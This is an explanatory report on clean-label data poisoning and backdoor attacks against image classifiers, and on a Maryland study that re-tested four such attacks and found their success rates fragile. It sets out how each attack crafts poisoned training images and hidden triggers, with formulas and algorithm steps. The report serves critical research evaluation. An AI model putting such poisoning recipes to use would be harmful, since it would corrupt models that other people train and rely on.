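# Data poisoning attacks re-tested under standardized training: why reported success rates fell

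## What data poisoning attacks do and how their success is counted

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of the examples used to train a machine-learning model. Someone else trains the model on them without knowing this, and the model then makes errors that the attacker chose beforehand. Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups reported that such attacks on image classifiers work more often than not, and in one setting every time. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues at the University of Maryland then re-ran the best-known attacks under the same conditions. They found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021) that the success rates depended heavily on details of the test, and several fell steeply when those details changed. This report calls that paper the Maryland study, and the fixed test protocol and public score table that came with it the Maryland benchmark.

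### One frog, five ships

An image classifier is a function that uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn a photograph's pixels into a score for each possible label. It is trained on photographs that people have labelled. A loss function measures how badly the classifier does on these photographs, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, using one small batch of photographs at a time. All the layers but the last, together called the feature extractor, turn the image into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, its features. The last layer separates the labels with flat boundaries in the space of those vectors. Two images with nearly the same features therefore usually get the same label, even if they look very different to a person, and much poisoning research exploits this.

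Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, ran an experiment that fits most of the vocabulary. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Their attacker wants one particular photograph of a frog to come out as "ship". That frog is the target image. Whoever trains a model on the doctored data is the victim, and the word covers the trained model too. (Frogs and ships are harmless stand-ins. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, imagine a suitcase that a luggage scanner should pass as safe.)

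The attacker can take five photographs of ships, the base images, and change their pixels slightly to make the poisons. The attacker cannot edit the frog or add a copy of it labeled "ship" to the training data. The poisons keep their correct label, "ship", and a person who checks them should still see ships, so researchers call them clean-label. The attack has two limits. The poison budget is the number of training images the attacker may alter, in this case five out of 500, or 1%. The perturbation bound, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change on its scale from 0 to 255. Zhu and colleagues allowed a tenth of the scale, 25.5/255, which is generous.

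The clean-label rule fits an attacker outside the victim's organization who leaves pictures on the web for a scraper to collect and someone else to label. It also counters the obvious defence of looking for mislabelled images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 poisons, most of them with wrong labels, among 50,000 training images, then scored every image with a classifier trained on about a thousand trusted examples. They inspected the 300 most suspicious images by hand and found about 20 plainly mislabelled poisons, though one or two would be enough to alarm a careful victim.

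The frog attack is triggerless, meaning that it makes the victim model misclassify a particular, unaltered test image. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger, usually a small patch, and poisons training images of ships so that the model classifies any photograph with the patch on it as a ship. The attacker then has to get the patch onto the photograph at test time. This is easy enough with a traffic sign, and *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) mentions a sticker that changes a model's label for a sign from "stop sign" to "speed limit". In other cases it is impossible. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a retailer who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's e-mail. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, so it has to use a triggerless attack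 and choose the target messages in advance.

The victim also makes choices that the attacker usually can't control. In transfer learning, the victim starts from a network already trained on other data, and either trains a new last layer or fine-tunes the whole network. Zhu and colleagues' victims started from networks trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and, in the main experiments, trained the last layer on 500 others, including the five poisons. In training from scratch, every layer starts from random weights, and the poisons are in the data throughout training. Many victims also use data augmentation, randomly cropping and flipping each photograph every time they use it, so the network rarely trains on the exact pixels that the attacker tuned. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the victim's network, perhaps because both downloaded the same public one, and black-box if not. Some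 papers add a gray-box category, where the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

The success rate is the share of trials in which the trained victim gives the attacker's chosen label to the target image, or to images that carry the trigger. The counting differs between the two kinds of attack more than the shared name suggests. A triggerless trial means making the poisons, training a victim on them and showing it the frog, and the outcome is a single yes or no. If the frog comes out as "airplane", Shafahi and colleagues count a failure. A backdoor trial yields a whole percentage from one victim. Turner and colleagues define it as

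$$\Pr\big[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{chosen}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{chosen}}\big],$$

where $f$ is the trained victim, $T$ pastes the trigger onto image $x$, and $y$ is the image's true label. In words: of all the test images that are not ships, how many does the victim call ships once the patch is on? The figure looks precise because it averages over thousands of images. They all pass through the same trained network, though, and if that training run happened to go the attacker's way, it did so for all of them together.

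### Why every attack has to guess

On paper the attacker's task has a clean form. In the notation of Geiping and colleagues, for one target image:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

$F(x,\theta)$ is the output of the network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The right-hand side is the victim's normal training, which finds weights that fit the $N$ training images to their labels $y_i$. The attacker has added a change $\Delta_i$ to image $i$. The poison budget requires $\Delta_i$ to be zero for all but a few images, and no entry of $\Delta_i$ may exceed ε. The left-hand side is the attacker's objective, a low loss for classifying the frog $x^t$ as a ship, $y^{\text{adv}}$. The problem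 has two levels because the attacker chooses the data, but the attack's success depends on the weights that the victim's training then produces.

To improve a poison, the attacker needs to know how the loss on the frog responds when one pixel of one ship changes. That influence runs through $\theta(\Delta)$, and so through every step of the training run. Researchers have solved the problem directly for simple models such as support vector machines and logistic regression. For a deep network, the attacker would have to differentiate back through the entire run (100,000 steps for the networks that Turner and colleagues trained) each time they adjusted the poisons, which Geiping and colleagues call intractable. *MetaPoison* (2020) recounts that earlier failures of this approach had led one group to conclude in 2017 that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms do.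 The method in that paper follows the training for just a couple of steps at a time, but Geiping and colleagues estimate that it still takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data.

Even an exact derivative would apply to only one training run. The attacker does not know the victim's random starting weights, batch order or crops, so there is no single $\theta(\Delta)$ to optimize for.

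So attackers replace the inner problem with an easier one, and the replacement always contains a guess about the victim. The four attacks on which the Maryland study concentrated guess differently:

- Feature Collision, by Shafahi and colleagues, gives a poison nearly the same features as the target image. The guess is that the victim's feature extractor will stay much as the attacker found it.
- Convex Polytope, by Zhu and colleagues, surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons, using a set of substitute networks. It presumes that the victim's network resembles the substitutes, and that the victim fits its training data very closely.
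- Clean-Label Backdoor, by Turner and colleagues, makes the base images hard to recognize so that the victim leans on the trigger instead. The attacker measures "hard" on a separate network and hopes that the victim's network agrees.
- Hidden Trigger Backdoor, by Saha and colleagues, gives the poisons the features of images that carry the trigger, without showing the trigger itself. Like Feature Collision, it relies on features that hold still.

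These guesses are all plausible. Many practitioners, for example, download a public feature extractor and retrain only the last layer. But an attack succeeds only if its guess about the victim is right, and the researchers who tested each attack also chose the victim.

### The rates in the original papers

| Attack and source | Victim | Poisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision, Shafahi and colleagues | Dog or fish; new last layer | 1 | 100% (1,099 target images) |
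| Feature Collision, same paper | Ten classes; all layers retrained | 50 | About 60% (30 trials) |
| Convex Polytope, Zhu and colleagues | Ten classes; new last layer; weights unknown to the attacker | 5 | Near or above 50% on most of eight network designs |
| Clean-Label Backdoor, Turner and colleagues | Ten classes; trained from scratch, no augmentation | 75 | Above 50% for half of the ten labels |
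| Hidden Trigger Backdoor, Saha and colleagues | Two classes (ImageNet pairs); new last layer | 100 | 56% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor, same paper | Twenty classes; new last layer | 400 | 69% |

Shafahi and colleagues explain the perfect score in the top row by noting that the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it was certain to reproduce every label, including the poison's. They add that 100% is not generally possible in transfer learning. When they let the victim retrain all its layers, a single poison stopped working, because the network adjusted its early layers and grouped the poison with images of its own class again. Reaching 60% took 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target image blended in. That rate comes from 30 trials, so its standard error is about nine percentage points. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on airplane photographs that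 the network already classified with low confidence, against 53% on random ones. The network was a scaled-down AlexNet, an old design, which classified 74.5% of clean test images correctly. The researchers chose it to keep running times short, since each experiment meant retraining the network hundreds of times, but a real victim would be unlikely to choose a network for that reason.

Zhu and colleagues took on a harder task, in which the attacker never sees the victim's weights. Feature Collision never passed a 50% success rate on the same victims. But they tuned the victim's training to overfit the 500 images, arguing that a "rational victim" usually does. Their success rates also come from a single pair of classes, with images of frogs attacked using images of ships. Their only example from other classes is a fish attacked using images of hooks. When the victim retrained all its layers,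 the basic attack hardly ever worked. A stronger version, which applies the same idea at several depths of the network, succeeded more than 60% of the time against designs that were among the attacker's substitutes, but GoogLeNet, a rather different design, remained very hard to poison.

Only the Clean-Label Backdoor figures come from victims trained from scratch, but they depend on how far the attacker may distort the base images. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the work by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, reported more than 70% success for the label "airplane" at the middle and larger perturbation bounds tested, with the same 75 poisons (0.15% of the training set). They found on inspection that the largest bounds visibly distorted the images, the middle ones occasionally produced an image that looked mislabelled, and only the smallest gave plausible images throughout. They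 went on to use one of the small bounds, which produced the table's figure of "above 50% for half of the labels".

Saha and colleagues instead measured the victim's accuracy on images that carry the trigger. With two classes, any wrong answer must be the attacker's answer, so an accuracy of 43.7% on pairs of classes from ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection) amounts to a success rate of 56%. On pairs from CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 18.2%, a success rate of 82%. The twenty-class figure of 69% applies when the trigger only has to work on images of one class chosen by the attacker. When it had to work on images of any class, the rate was 31%, where chance would give 5%. With a thousand classes and one chosen class, it was 36%. The success rates reported for this attack in one paper therefore range from 31% to 82%, depending on the victim and on what counts as a success.

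Readers of these numbers were already uneasy about poisoning. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organizations, from large companies to government bodies, and asked each to name the attack on machine learning that would hurt it most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model stealing with six. Geiping and colleagues later wrote that practitioners had "ranked" poisoning as the most serious attack, and the Maryland study opens with the same survey as a reason to examine the threat more closely. "Ranked" is a slight overstatement, because each organization named only one attack and most of the votes went to attacks other than poisoning, including four to backdoors, which the survey listed separately. The interviewers suspected that the worry came from Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse, but that case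 is very different from an attack that uses five doctored ships. Still, the worry had some basis, since *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) later reported cases of poisoning in practice. Of the 25 organizations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, only three said that they secured their machine-learning systems at all.

An organization in that position would want to know how likely an attack is to work on its own models. A published success rate may not predict this, because it measures the attack against a victim that someone chose for the test, and it doesn't separate the attack's contribution from the victim's.

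## How the four re-tested attacks work

Each of the four attacks replaces the attacker's two-level problem with a simpler goal, such as bringing one feature vector close to another. Attackers can check on their own computer whether they have met that goal before any victim trains on the data.

This section uses the same notation for all four attacks. A feature extractor $\phi$ turns an image $x$ into its feature vector $\phi(x)$. The target image is $x_t$ (the frog), and the attacker makes the poison $x_p$ from a base image $x_b$ (a ship). The squared straight-line distance between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is $\|a-b\|_2^2$, and the largest difference in any single entry is $\|a-b\|_\infty$. The perturbation bound is therefore $\|x_p-x_b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$.

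### Feature Collision

Shafahi and colleagues look for an image that is close to the ship in its pixels and close to the frog in its features:

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

The first term is small when the poison's features match the target's, and the second is small when the poison still looks like the base image. β sets the relative weight of the two terms. Both can be small at once because a photograph has far more pixel values than the extractor has features, and many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the features.

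The attacker starts from the base image and repeats two steps, keeping the network's weights fixed throughout:

$$\hat{x}_i=x_{i-1}-\lambda\nabla_x\|\phi(x_{i-1})-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2,\qquad x_i=\frac{\hat{x}_i+\lambda\beta x_b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

The first step adjusts the pixels to bring the image's features closer to the frog's, with λ as the step size. The second takes a weighted average of the result and the original ship, which moves the pixels back toward the ship's. In the dog-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They chose 3 units because it was the smallest distance between any two of their training images.

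This objective penalizes changes to pixels but doesn't limit them. To enforce a perturbation bound, Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore drop the second term and clip every pixel to within ε of the base image after each step. Shafahi and colleagues had done the same with a bound of 2/255, and their one-poison attack on dogs and fish still succeeded every time.

Before retraining, the network classifies the finished poison as a frog because the image has a frog's features. But the poison is labeled "ship", so when the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary moves so that the poison falls on the ship side. The target's features are very close to the poison's, so the target usually ends up on the ship side too. The target isn't in the training data, so retraining doesn't correct this error. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, the boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly during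 the first pass through the data.

### The same poison in two networks

A small example with invented numbers shows the attack succeed and then fail. Suppose an extractor produces only two features, $(u,v)$. The target frog has features (4, 1) and the base ship has features (1, 4). The attacker turns the ship into a poison with features (3.9, 1.1), which reduces its squared distance from the target from 18 to 0.02. The victim's training set also contains two ordinary frogs at (3, 0) and (5, 0), and an ordinary ship at (1, 4).

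The last layer computes a score from the two features and outputs "ship" if the score is positive. If training always settles on the boundary that leaves the widest gap on both sides, the score is $2v-u-2$ without the poison and $v-0.55$ with it.

| Image | Label in training | Features | Score without poison | Score with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frog | frog | (3, 0) | −5 | −0.55 |
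| Ordinary frog | frog | (5, 0) | −7 | −0.55 |
| Ordinary ship | ship | (1, 4) | 5 | 3.45 |
| Poison | ship | (3.9, 1.1) | −3.7 | 0.55 |
| Target frog | none | (4, 1) | −4 | **0.45** |

The new rule classifies every training image correctly, including the poison, and labels the target a ship. The boundary has turned by about 27 degrees, close to the average that Shafahi and colleagues measured.

In this simplified example, a second network maps the same five images to the same points as the first, except for the poison, which it maps to (1.3, 3.8). The squared distance between poison and target is now 15.13 instead of 0.02. The rule from the clean data already classifies the poison as a ship, with a score of 4.3. Retraining therefore turns the boundary by about two and a half degrees, and the target is still classified as a frog.

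The second network could belong to a victim who downloaded a different model from the attacker's. It could also be the attacker's network after the victim has retrained all its layers. Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poison failed in that case, and the last layer's boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree. Their explanation is that a poison exploits a flaw in the early layers that makes the network mistake a ship for a frog, and that training on the poison with its correct label repairs this flaw.

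Their remedy was to blend the target into each base image before starting,

$$x_b\leftarrow\gamma x_t+(1-\gamma)x_b,$$

with γ at 20% or 30%, and to use many different base images. A network that wants to keep the target among the frogs then has to find features that separate it from all of these poisons, although every one of them contains a faint copy of it. The network in their experiments often failed at this and moved the target over to the other class along with the poisons. The boundary again hardly turned, so this attack succeeds by a different route from the one in the table. It needs three things together (the collision, the overlay and the variety of base images), and in their tests it stopped being reliable when they left out any one of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the 30% overlay when they rebuilt the attack.

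Plain Feature Collision assumes that the victim uses the attacker's feature extractor and hardly changes it. The overlay relaxes the second assumption but makes the poisons look a little like the target.

### Convex Polytope

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network could try to make the poison collide with the target in many networks at once. Zhu and colleagues tested this and found two problems. First, the poison must match the target on hundreds or thousands of features in every network, and often the easiest way to do that is to make the target visible in the poison. When they used photographs of hooks to attack a photograph of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one hook photograph and almost a whole fish in another. Second, a poison that collides with the target in all of the attacker's networks may still not collide with it in the victim's.

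So they asked for less. A convex combination of several points is a weighted average whose weights are zero or more and add up to 1. All the convex combinations of two points form the line segment between them, those of three points form a triangle, and those of a larger set fill a solid shape called a convex polytope. Zhu and colleagues prove that the following two statements are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" also labels the target "ship".
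2. The target's feature vector is a convex combination of the poisons' feature vectors.

The second statement implies the first because the last layer is linear. It labels an image $x$ "ship" when the score for "ship" is higher than the score for every other label $i$, that is, when $w_{\text{ship}}\cdot\phi(x)+b_{\text{ship}}>w_i\cdot\phi(x)+b_i$. If several points satisfy a linear inequality, so does any weighted average of them. Conversely, if the target lies outside the polytope, a flat boundary separates the two, and a classifier with that boundary can label the poisons "ship" and the target something else.

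This gives the attacker freedom to place poisons farther from the target, as the invented numbers show. Two poisons with features (2.5, 1.5) and (5.5, 0.5) average exactly to the target's (4, 1), so any linear rule that scores both above zero also scores the target above zero. This holds even though each poison is 1.58 units from the target, farther than the two ordinary frogs at 1.41 units. The single poison at (3.9, 1.1) is much closer but doesn't guarantee the same result. The rule $2.9-u+v$ also classifies that whole training set correctly, yet it scores the poison 0.1 and the target −0.1. Training is unlikely to end on a boundary so close to both points, but it could.

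To get the target inside the polytope, or close to it, in each of $m$ substitute networks, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\{x_p^{(j)}\},\{c^{(i)}\}}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c^{(i)}_j\,\phi^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})\big\|_2^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|_2^2}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c^{(i)}_j\ge0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c^{(i)}_j=1,\quad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

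Here $j$ indexes the $k$ poisons (five in their experiments) and $i$ indexes the networks. The sum over $j$ is the weighted average of the poisons' features, and the numerator is its squared distance from the target. Dividing by the squared size of the target's feature vector stops a network with large feature values from dominating the total. Each network has its own weights $c^{(i)}$, so the target may be in a different part of the polytope in each. Equal weights only put the average of the poisons on the target, and the poisons themselves can still be far from it, so Zhu and colleagues aren't quite right to describe Feature Collision as the special case in which all the weights are equal.

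In each round, the algorithm holds the poisons fixed while it finds the best weights for each network, then holds the weights fixed while it takes one gradient step on the pixels and clips them to the bound. It runs for up to 4,000 rounds. The main experiments used 18 substitute networks, three for each of six designs. Zhu and colleagues also switched off a random subset of each network's units in every round (dropout), so the poisons had to work across a huge number of slightly different networks, which didn't all have to be stored in memory.

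The objective reaches zero as soon as the target touches the polytope, so nothing moves the target further in. The target therefore tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference between networks can put it outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, later fixed the weights at equal values to hold the target near the centre.

For the proof to apply to a victim, the victim's extractor must place the target inside the polytope, and its last layer must classify every poison as a ship. The first condition requires the victim's network to resemble the substitutes. The original tests used heavily overfitted victims to meet the second. Both conditions assume that the victim keeps its extractor frozen and retrains only the last layer. If the victim retrains every layer, drawing all the poisons from one class becomes a handicap for the attacker, because a good network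 can learn what distinguishes ships from frogs and classify the poisons accordingly. Zhu and colleagues observed that networks that generalize well were easier to poison when only the last layer was retrained, and suggested that the same quality may protect a victim that retrains all its layers. Schwarzschild and colleagues write the objective with a single network, so the first condition is easy to meet if the victim uses that network and hard otherwise.

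### Clean-Label Backdoor

When a victim trains a model from scratch, the attacker has no feature extractor to target until training ends. Turner and colleagues therefore change which parts of an image are useful for the model to learn, rather than trying to place images in feature space.

In *BadNets*, the 2017 work that introduced backdoor attacks, the attacker pastes a patch onto a picture of a frog and labels it "ship". Nothing else in the picture suggests a ship, so the network learns to rely on the patch. Turner and colleagues first tried the same patch on correctly labelled ships, and it barely worked. Even when they patched a quarter of the images in a class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten labels. A picture of a ship has many other features that the network can use to classify it, so the network doesn't need to rely on the patch.

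Their solution is to spoil the ship first:

$$\hat{x}=x_b+\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x_b+\delta,\,y_b;\,\theta)$$

The attacker keeps the weights θ of a separate, already trained network fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the correct label $y_b$. The change δ is called an adversarial perturbation. It leaves an image that a person still recognizes as a ship but that a network finds hard to classify. The attacker then pastes the patch $p$ onto it,

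$$x_p=\hat{x}\odot(1-m)+p\odot m,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 at the patch's location and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The label remains "ship".

Training gives more weight to images that the network currently gets wrong, so these poisoned ships have a large influence, and the patch is the easiest way to classify them correctly. Turner and colleagues checked this by poisoning 300 automobile images and tracking the loss during training. The loss on the poisoned images stayed as low as on ordinary images, or lower. It stayed high to the end when measured on the same images without the patch, so the network had learned the patch and hardly anything about the cars.

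The attack's success depends on how the images are made hard to classify. Blending each base image toward another class with a generative network worked less well than adversarial perturbation. The researchers suggest this is because the blended images were blurry. A network can classify a blurry image by giving the patch a slight weight, but at test time the patch has to outweigh the features of a clear frog. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the network learns to rely on the patch even when other features point to a different class. An experiment with random noise is consistent with this explanation. Adding a little noise before the patch usually strengthened the attack, but adding a lot ruined it.

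This attack depends less on the victim's network than the two triggerless attacks do. When Turner and colleagues computed the perturbations on a network with a very different design, trained on other photographs, the attack became weaker but still worked. However, the attack needs a patch that stays in place during training. Their patch was a 3-by-3 black-and-white pattern in one corner. A horizontal flip moves it to the opposite side and a crop can cut it off, and using both made the attack essentially ineffective. Repeating the pattern in all four corners fixed this, because a flip then changes nothing and a crop always leaves some of the pattern visible. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the attack with a patch in one corner.

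Their version also differs from the basic attack by applying the perturbation bound to the patched image, which makes the patch itself faint. Turner and colleagues had tested faint patches on the label "dog" and found that the attack failed with 75 poisons and needed about 300, although an attacker could recover much of the lost effectiveness by using the full-strength patch at test time.

### Hidden Trigger Backdoor

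A patch in the training data is a clue that a careful victim might find. Saha and colleagues remove it by applying Feature Collision to a different image. They paste the patch onto a frog, by the same formula as above, to get $\tilde{x}_t$, and then solve

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x}_t)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-x_b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

The result looks like a ship, has the label "ship", and has the features of a frog with a patch on it. A victim who retrains the last layer moves the boundary so that this region of feature space belongs to the ships. At test time, the attacker pastes the patch onto a new frog, whose features fall in that region. The patch itself has never been in the training data. (Readers of the original paper should note that Saha and colleagues call the frogs the "source" and the ships the "target", which reverses the usual meaning in the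 triggerless papers.)

A poison made from one frog, with the patch in one position, might only work for that frog and that position. The full algorithm therefore makes 100 poisons together. In every round it draws 100 frogs at random, pastes the patch onto each at a random place, and pairs each poison with the nearest patched frog not already paired with another poison. It then takes one step to bring the features of each pair closer, and clips the pixels to the bound. Over 5,000 rounds, the poisons spread out over the region where the features of patched frogs tend to lie. This takes about five minutes on one graphics processor. Aghakhani and colleagues found that Convex Polytope with 18 substitute networks took about 17 hours to make five poisons.

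In the original tests, hiding the patch lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. The rate on pairs of ImageNet classes was 56%, compared with 58% for visibly patched images with wrong labels. With 400 poisons, the two rates were within a percentage point of each other.

But a hidden patch makes the attack depend entirely on $\phi$. In the Clean-Label Backdoor, the patch is in the pixels, so any network that trains on the poisons can learn it. A hidden-trigger poison contains no patch, and only the attacker's feature extractor connects it with patched frogs. Saha and colleagues expected the attack to weaken if the victim retrained more of the network. They tested this with poisons built on the features of an earlier layer, and the success rate fell from about 50% to 35% when the victim retrained three layers instead of one. Even then, the convolutional layers, which do most of the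 computation that turns pixels into features, stayed frozen. A victim who trains from scratch keeps nothing of the attacker's extractor, and Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that the attack is ineffective against such a victim. They designed a new hidden-trigger attack for that case, much as *Witches' Brew* had introduced a triggerless one.

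## Rebuilding the original experiments with random targets and more trials

In the original papers, each of the four attacks was tested on a victim model that fit the attack's assumptions. Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted to try the attacks on other victims, but a low success rate could mean either that the new victim was more resistant or that they had rebuilt the attack badly. So they first recreated one experiment from each paper as faithfully as they could and checked that the attack worked. Then they changed one setting at a time and measured the success rate again.

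### Four attacks, four kinds of test

Schwarzschild and colleagues went through the original papers and recorded which settings appeared anywhere in their experiments:

| Setting | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized pixel values | no | yes | no | yes |
| Data augmentation | no | no | yes | no |
| Stochastic gradient descent | no | no | yes | yes |
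| What the victim trains | last layer; all layers | last layer; all layers | every layer, from scratch | last layer |
| What the attacker knows | white-box | gray-box; black-box | black-box | white-box |
| Several substitute networks | no | yes | no | no |
| Smallest ε on CIFAR-10 | no fixed bound | 25.5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |

Normalizing rescales pixel values to a standard average and spread. Stochastic gradient descent is the usual way to train image networks, but the victim networks in the two triggerless papers were trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

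No setting in the table appears in all four papers, so nobody could tell from the published rates which attack was stronger. Even a direct comparison could mislead. Zhu and colleagues had tested Convex Polytope against Feature Collision, but Schwarzschild and colleagues object that one attack had a fixed limit on how much it could change each pixel, while the other was only penalized for large changes.

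### Ten, thirty or a hundred trials

The original tests were also small. By Schwarzschild and colleagues' count, the Feature Collision and Convex Polytope papers ran 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same trained networks, and the Hidden Trigger paper ran ten on CIFAR-10. (This leaves out the attack on dogs and fish, which had 1,099 target images.)

With so few trials, the observed success rate can be far from the true one by chance. Each trial ends in a yes or a no, so if the true rate is $p$, the result of a single trial has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $N$ independent trials divides the variance by $N$, and the square root of that is the standard error:

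$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

| Trials | True rate 50% | True rate 60% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 15.5 points | 9.5 points |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 8.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 4.9 points | 3.0 points |

The observed success rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The 60% that Shafahi and colleagues measured in 30 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 78%. With only ten trials, the range would have been 29% to 91%. Halving the error takes four times as many trials, and each trial requires retraining a network, so Schwarzschild and colleagues compromised on 100.

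The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. After 100 failures in a row, it gives an error of zero, as if the attack could never succeed. So when an attack had fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, the researchers set $p$ to one half, the value that makes the error largest. This is why their tables contain odd-looking entries such as "1% ± 5".

Each trial used a network drawn from ten trained networks of the same design, a random target image, a random base class and random base images from that class. Backdoor attacks were apparently tested the same way, with one patched target image and one success or failure recorded per trial, so a single lucky training run can't decide the whole result.

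### Every attack worked in its own setting

All four rebuilt experiments used CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Victim | Poisons | Bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | Small AlexNet; all layers retrained | 50 | none | 92% ± 2.7 |
| Convex Polytope | ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer design; last layer retrained on 500 images | 5 | 25.5/255 | 88% ± 3.2 |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | Narrow ResNet; trained from scratch | 500 | 16/255 | 86% ± 3.5 |
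| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | Modified AlexNet; last layer retrained on the full training set | 800 | 16/255 | 69% ± 4.6 |

So the attacks did reproduce when somebody else ran the same kind of experiment, even though they did worse in later tests.

Feature Collision even did much better than in its own paper, succeeding 92% of the time rather than about 60%. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Retraining the victims for 20 passes through the data rather than ten probably isn't the reason either, since Shafahi and colleagues saw most of the poisoning happen in the first pass. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

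The higher rate for Convex Polytope is easier to understand, because in the rebuilt version the attacker makes the poisons on the victim's own network. Zhu and colleagues built the attack for the much harder case where the attacker never sees the victim's weights, and it succeeded about half the time. The 88% is therefore a fair baseline for comparing other settings, but it doesn't confirm the paper's main claim that the poisons transfer to unknown networks. The Hidden Trigger result is hard to compare with the original 82% on CIFAR-10, because the original victims sorted images into two classes and the rebuilt ones into ten.

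The rebuilt rates are also less certain than their standard errors suggest. In a separate experiment on training set size, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran Convex Polytope again with five poisons among 500 images, apparently the same setup, and it succeeded in all 50 trials. Even if the true rate were 92%, the average over both experiments, 50 successes in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. For Hidden Trigger, an appendix table on swapping the trigger patches of the two backdoor attacks measures the change from a starting rate of 59% instead of 69%. The standard error covers chance in the draw of trials, but something else seems to have varied too. A ten-point difference between two of these tests is therefore weak evidence, though most of the falls that made the paper well known were several times larger.

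### Changing one thing at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues changed five conditions in each rebuilt experiment, one at a time: how the victim's network was trained, the network's design, the perturbation bound, the data used to train the feature extractor, and whether the attacker had access to the victim's network. Each change lowered the success rates of at least two attacks by more than 50 percentage points.

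This design shows which settings an attack depends on, but only because the attacks worked to begin with. If an attack's success rate falls from 92% to 4% when the victim switches to a different network, the switch is the most likely cause.

But the losses can't be added up. Feature Collision's five separate losses total 378 points, about four times the 92 it started with. Several of the changes nearly stopped the attack on their own, and the experiment doesn't show how they act together. Two moderate changes might stop an attack that survives either one alone, or the second might not weaken it further. Some of the "single" changes also included more than one change. For example, the victims that used data augmentation also had normalized pixel values, which was a second change for attacks that started without normalization.

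The drops in success rate are not a reliable ranking of the attacks' fragility, because the original experiments had different setups. Convex Polytope used five poisons and Hidden Trigger used 800, and one victim was trained from scratch while the others started from trained networks. An attack that drops 50 points from a setup that favored it may be no more fragile than one that drops 20 points from a stricter setup.

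### Fixed classes and mirrored targets

A sceptic might suspect that the original researchers had chosen easy classes. Shafahi and colleagues mostly attacked airplanes using frogs, and Zhu and colleagues attacked frogs using ships. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success rates "change dramatically" when each trial uses a random pair of classes, and they tested this by running both attacks on the original pairs only:

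| Attack | Original pair of classes | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 80% (airplane target, frog bases) | 92% |
| Convex Polytope | 83% (frog target, ship bases) | 88% |

Random pairs didn't lower either success rate. Feature Collision's rate was 12 points higher with them, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference (the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors). For Convex Polytope, the difference is five points with a standard error of five, so there may be no difference. "Dramatically" is too strong for these results. If anything, the original pairs made the attacks look weaker, which a reader wouldn't expect in a paper about exaggerated threats. Random sampling is still the better method because the result doesn't depend on just one of the 90 possible class pairs, but the choice of classes doesn't explain why the rates fell later.

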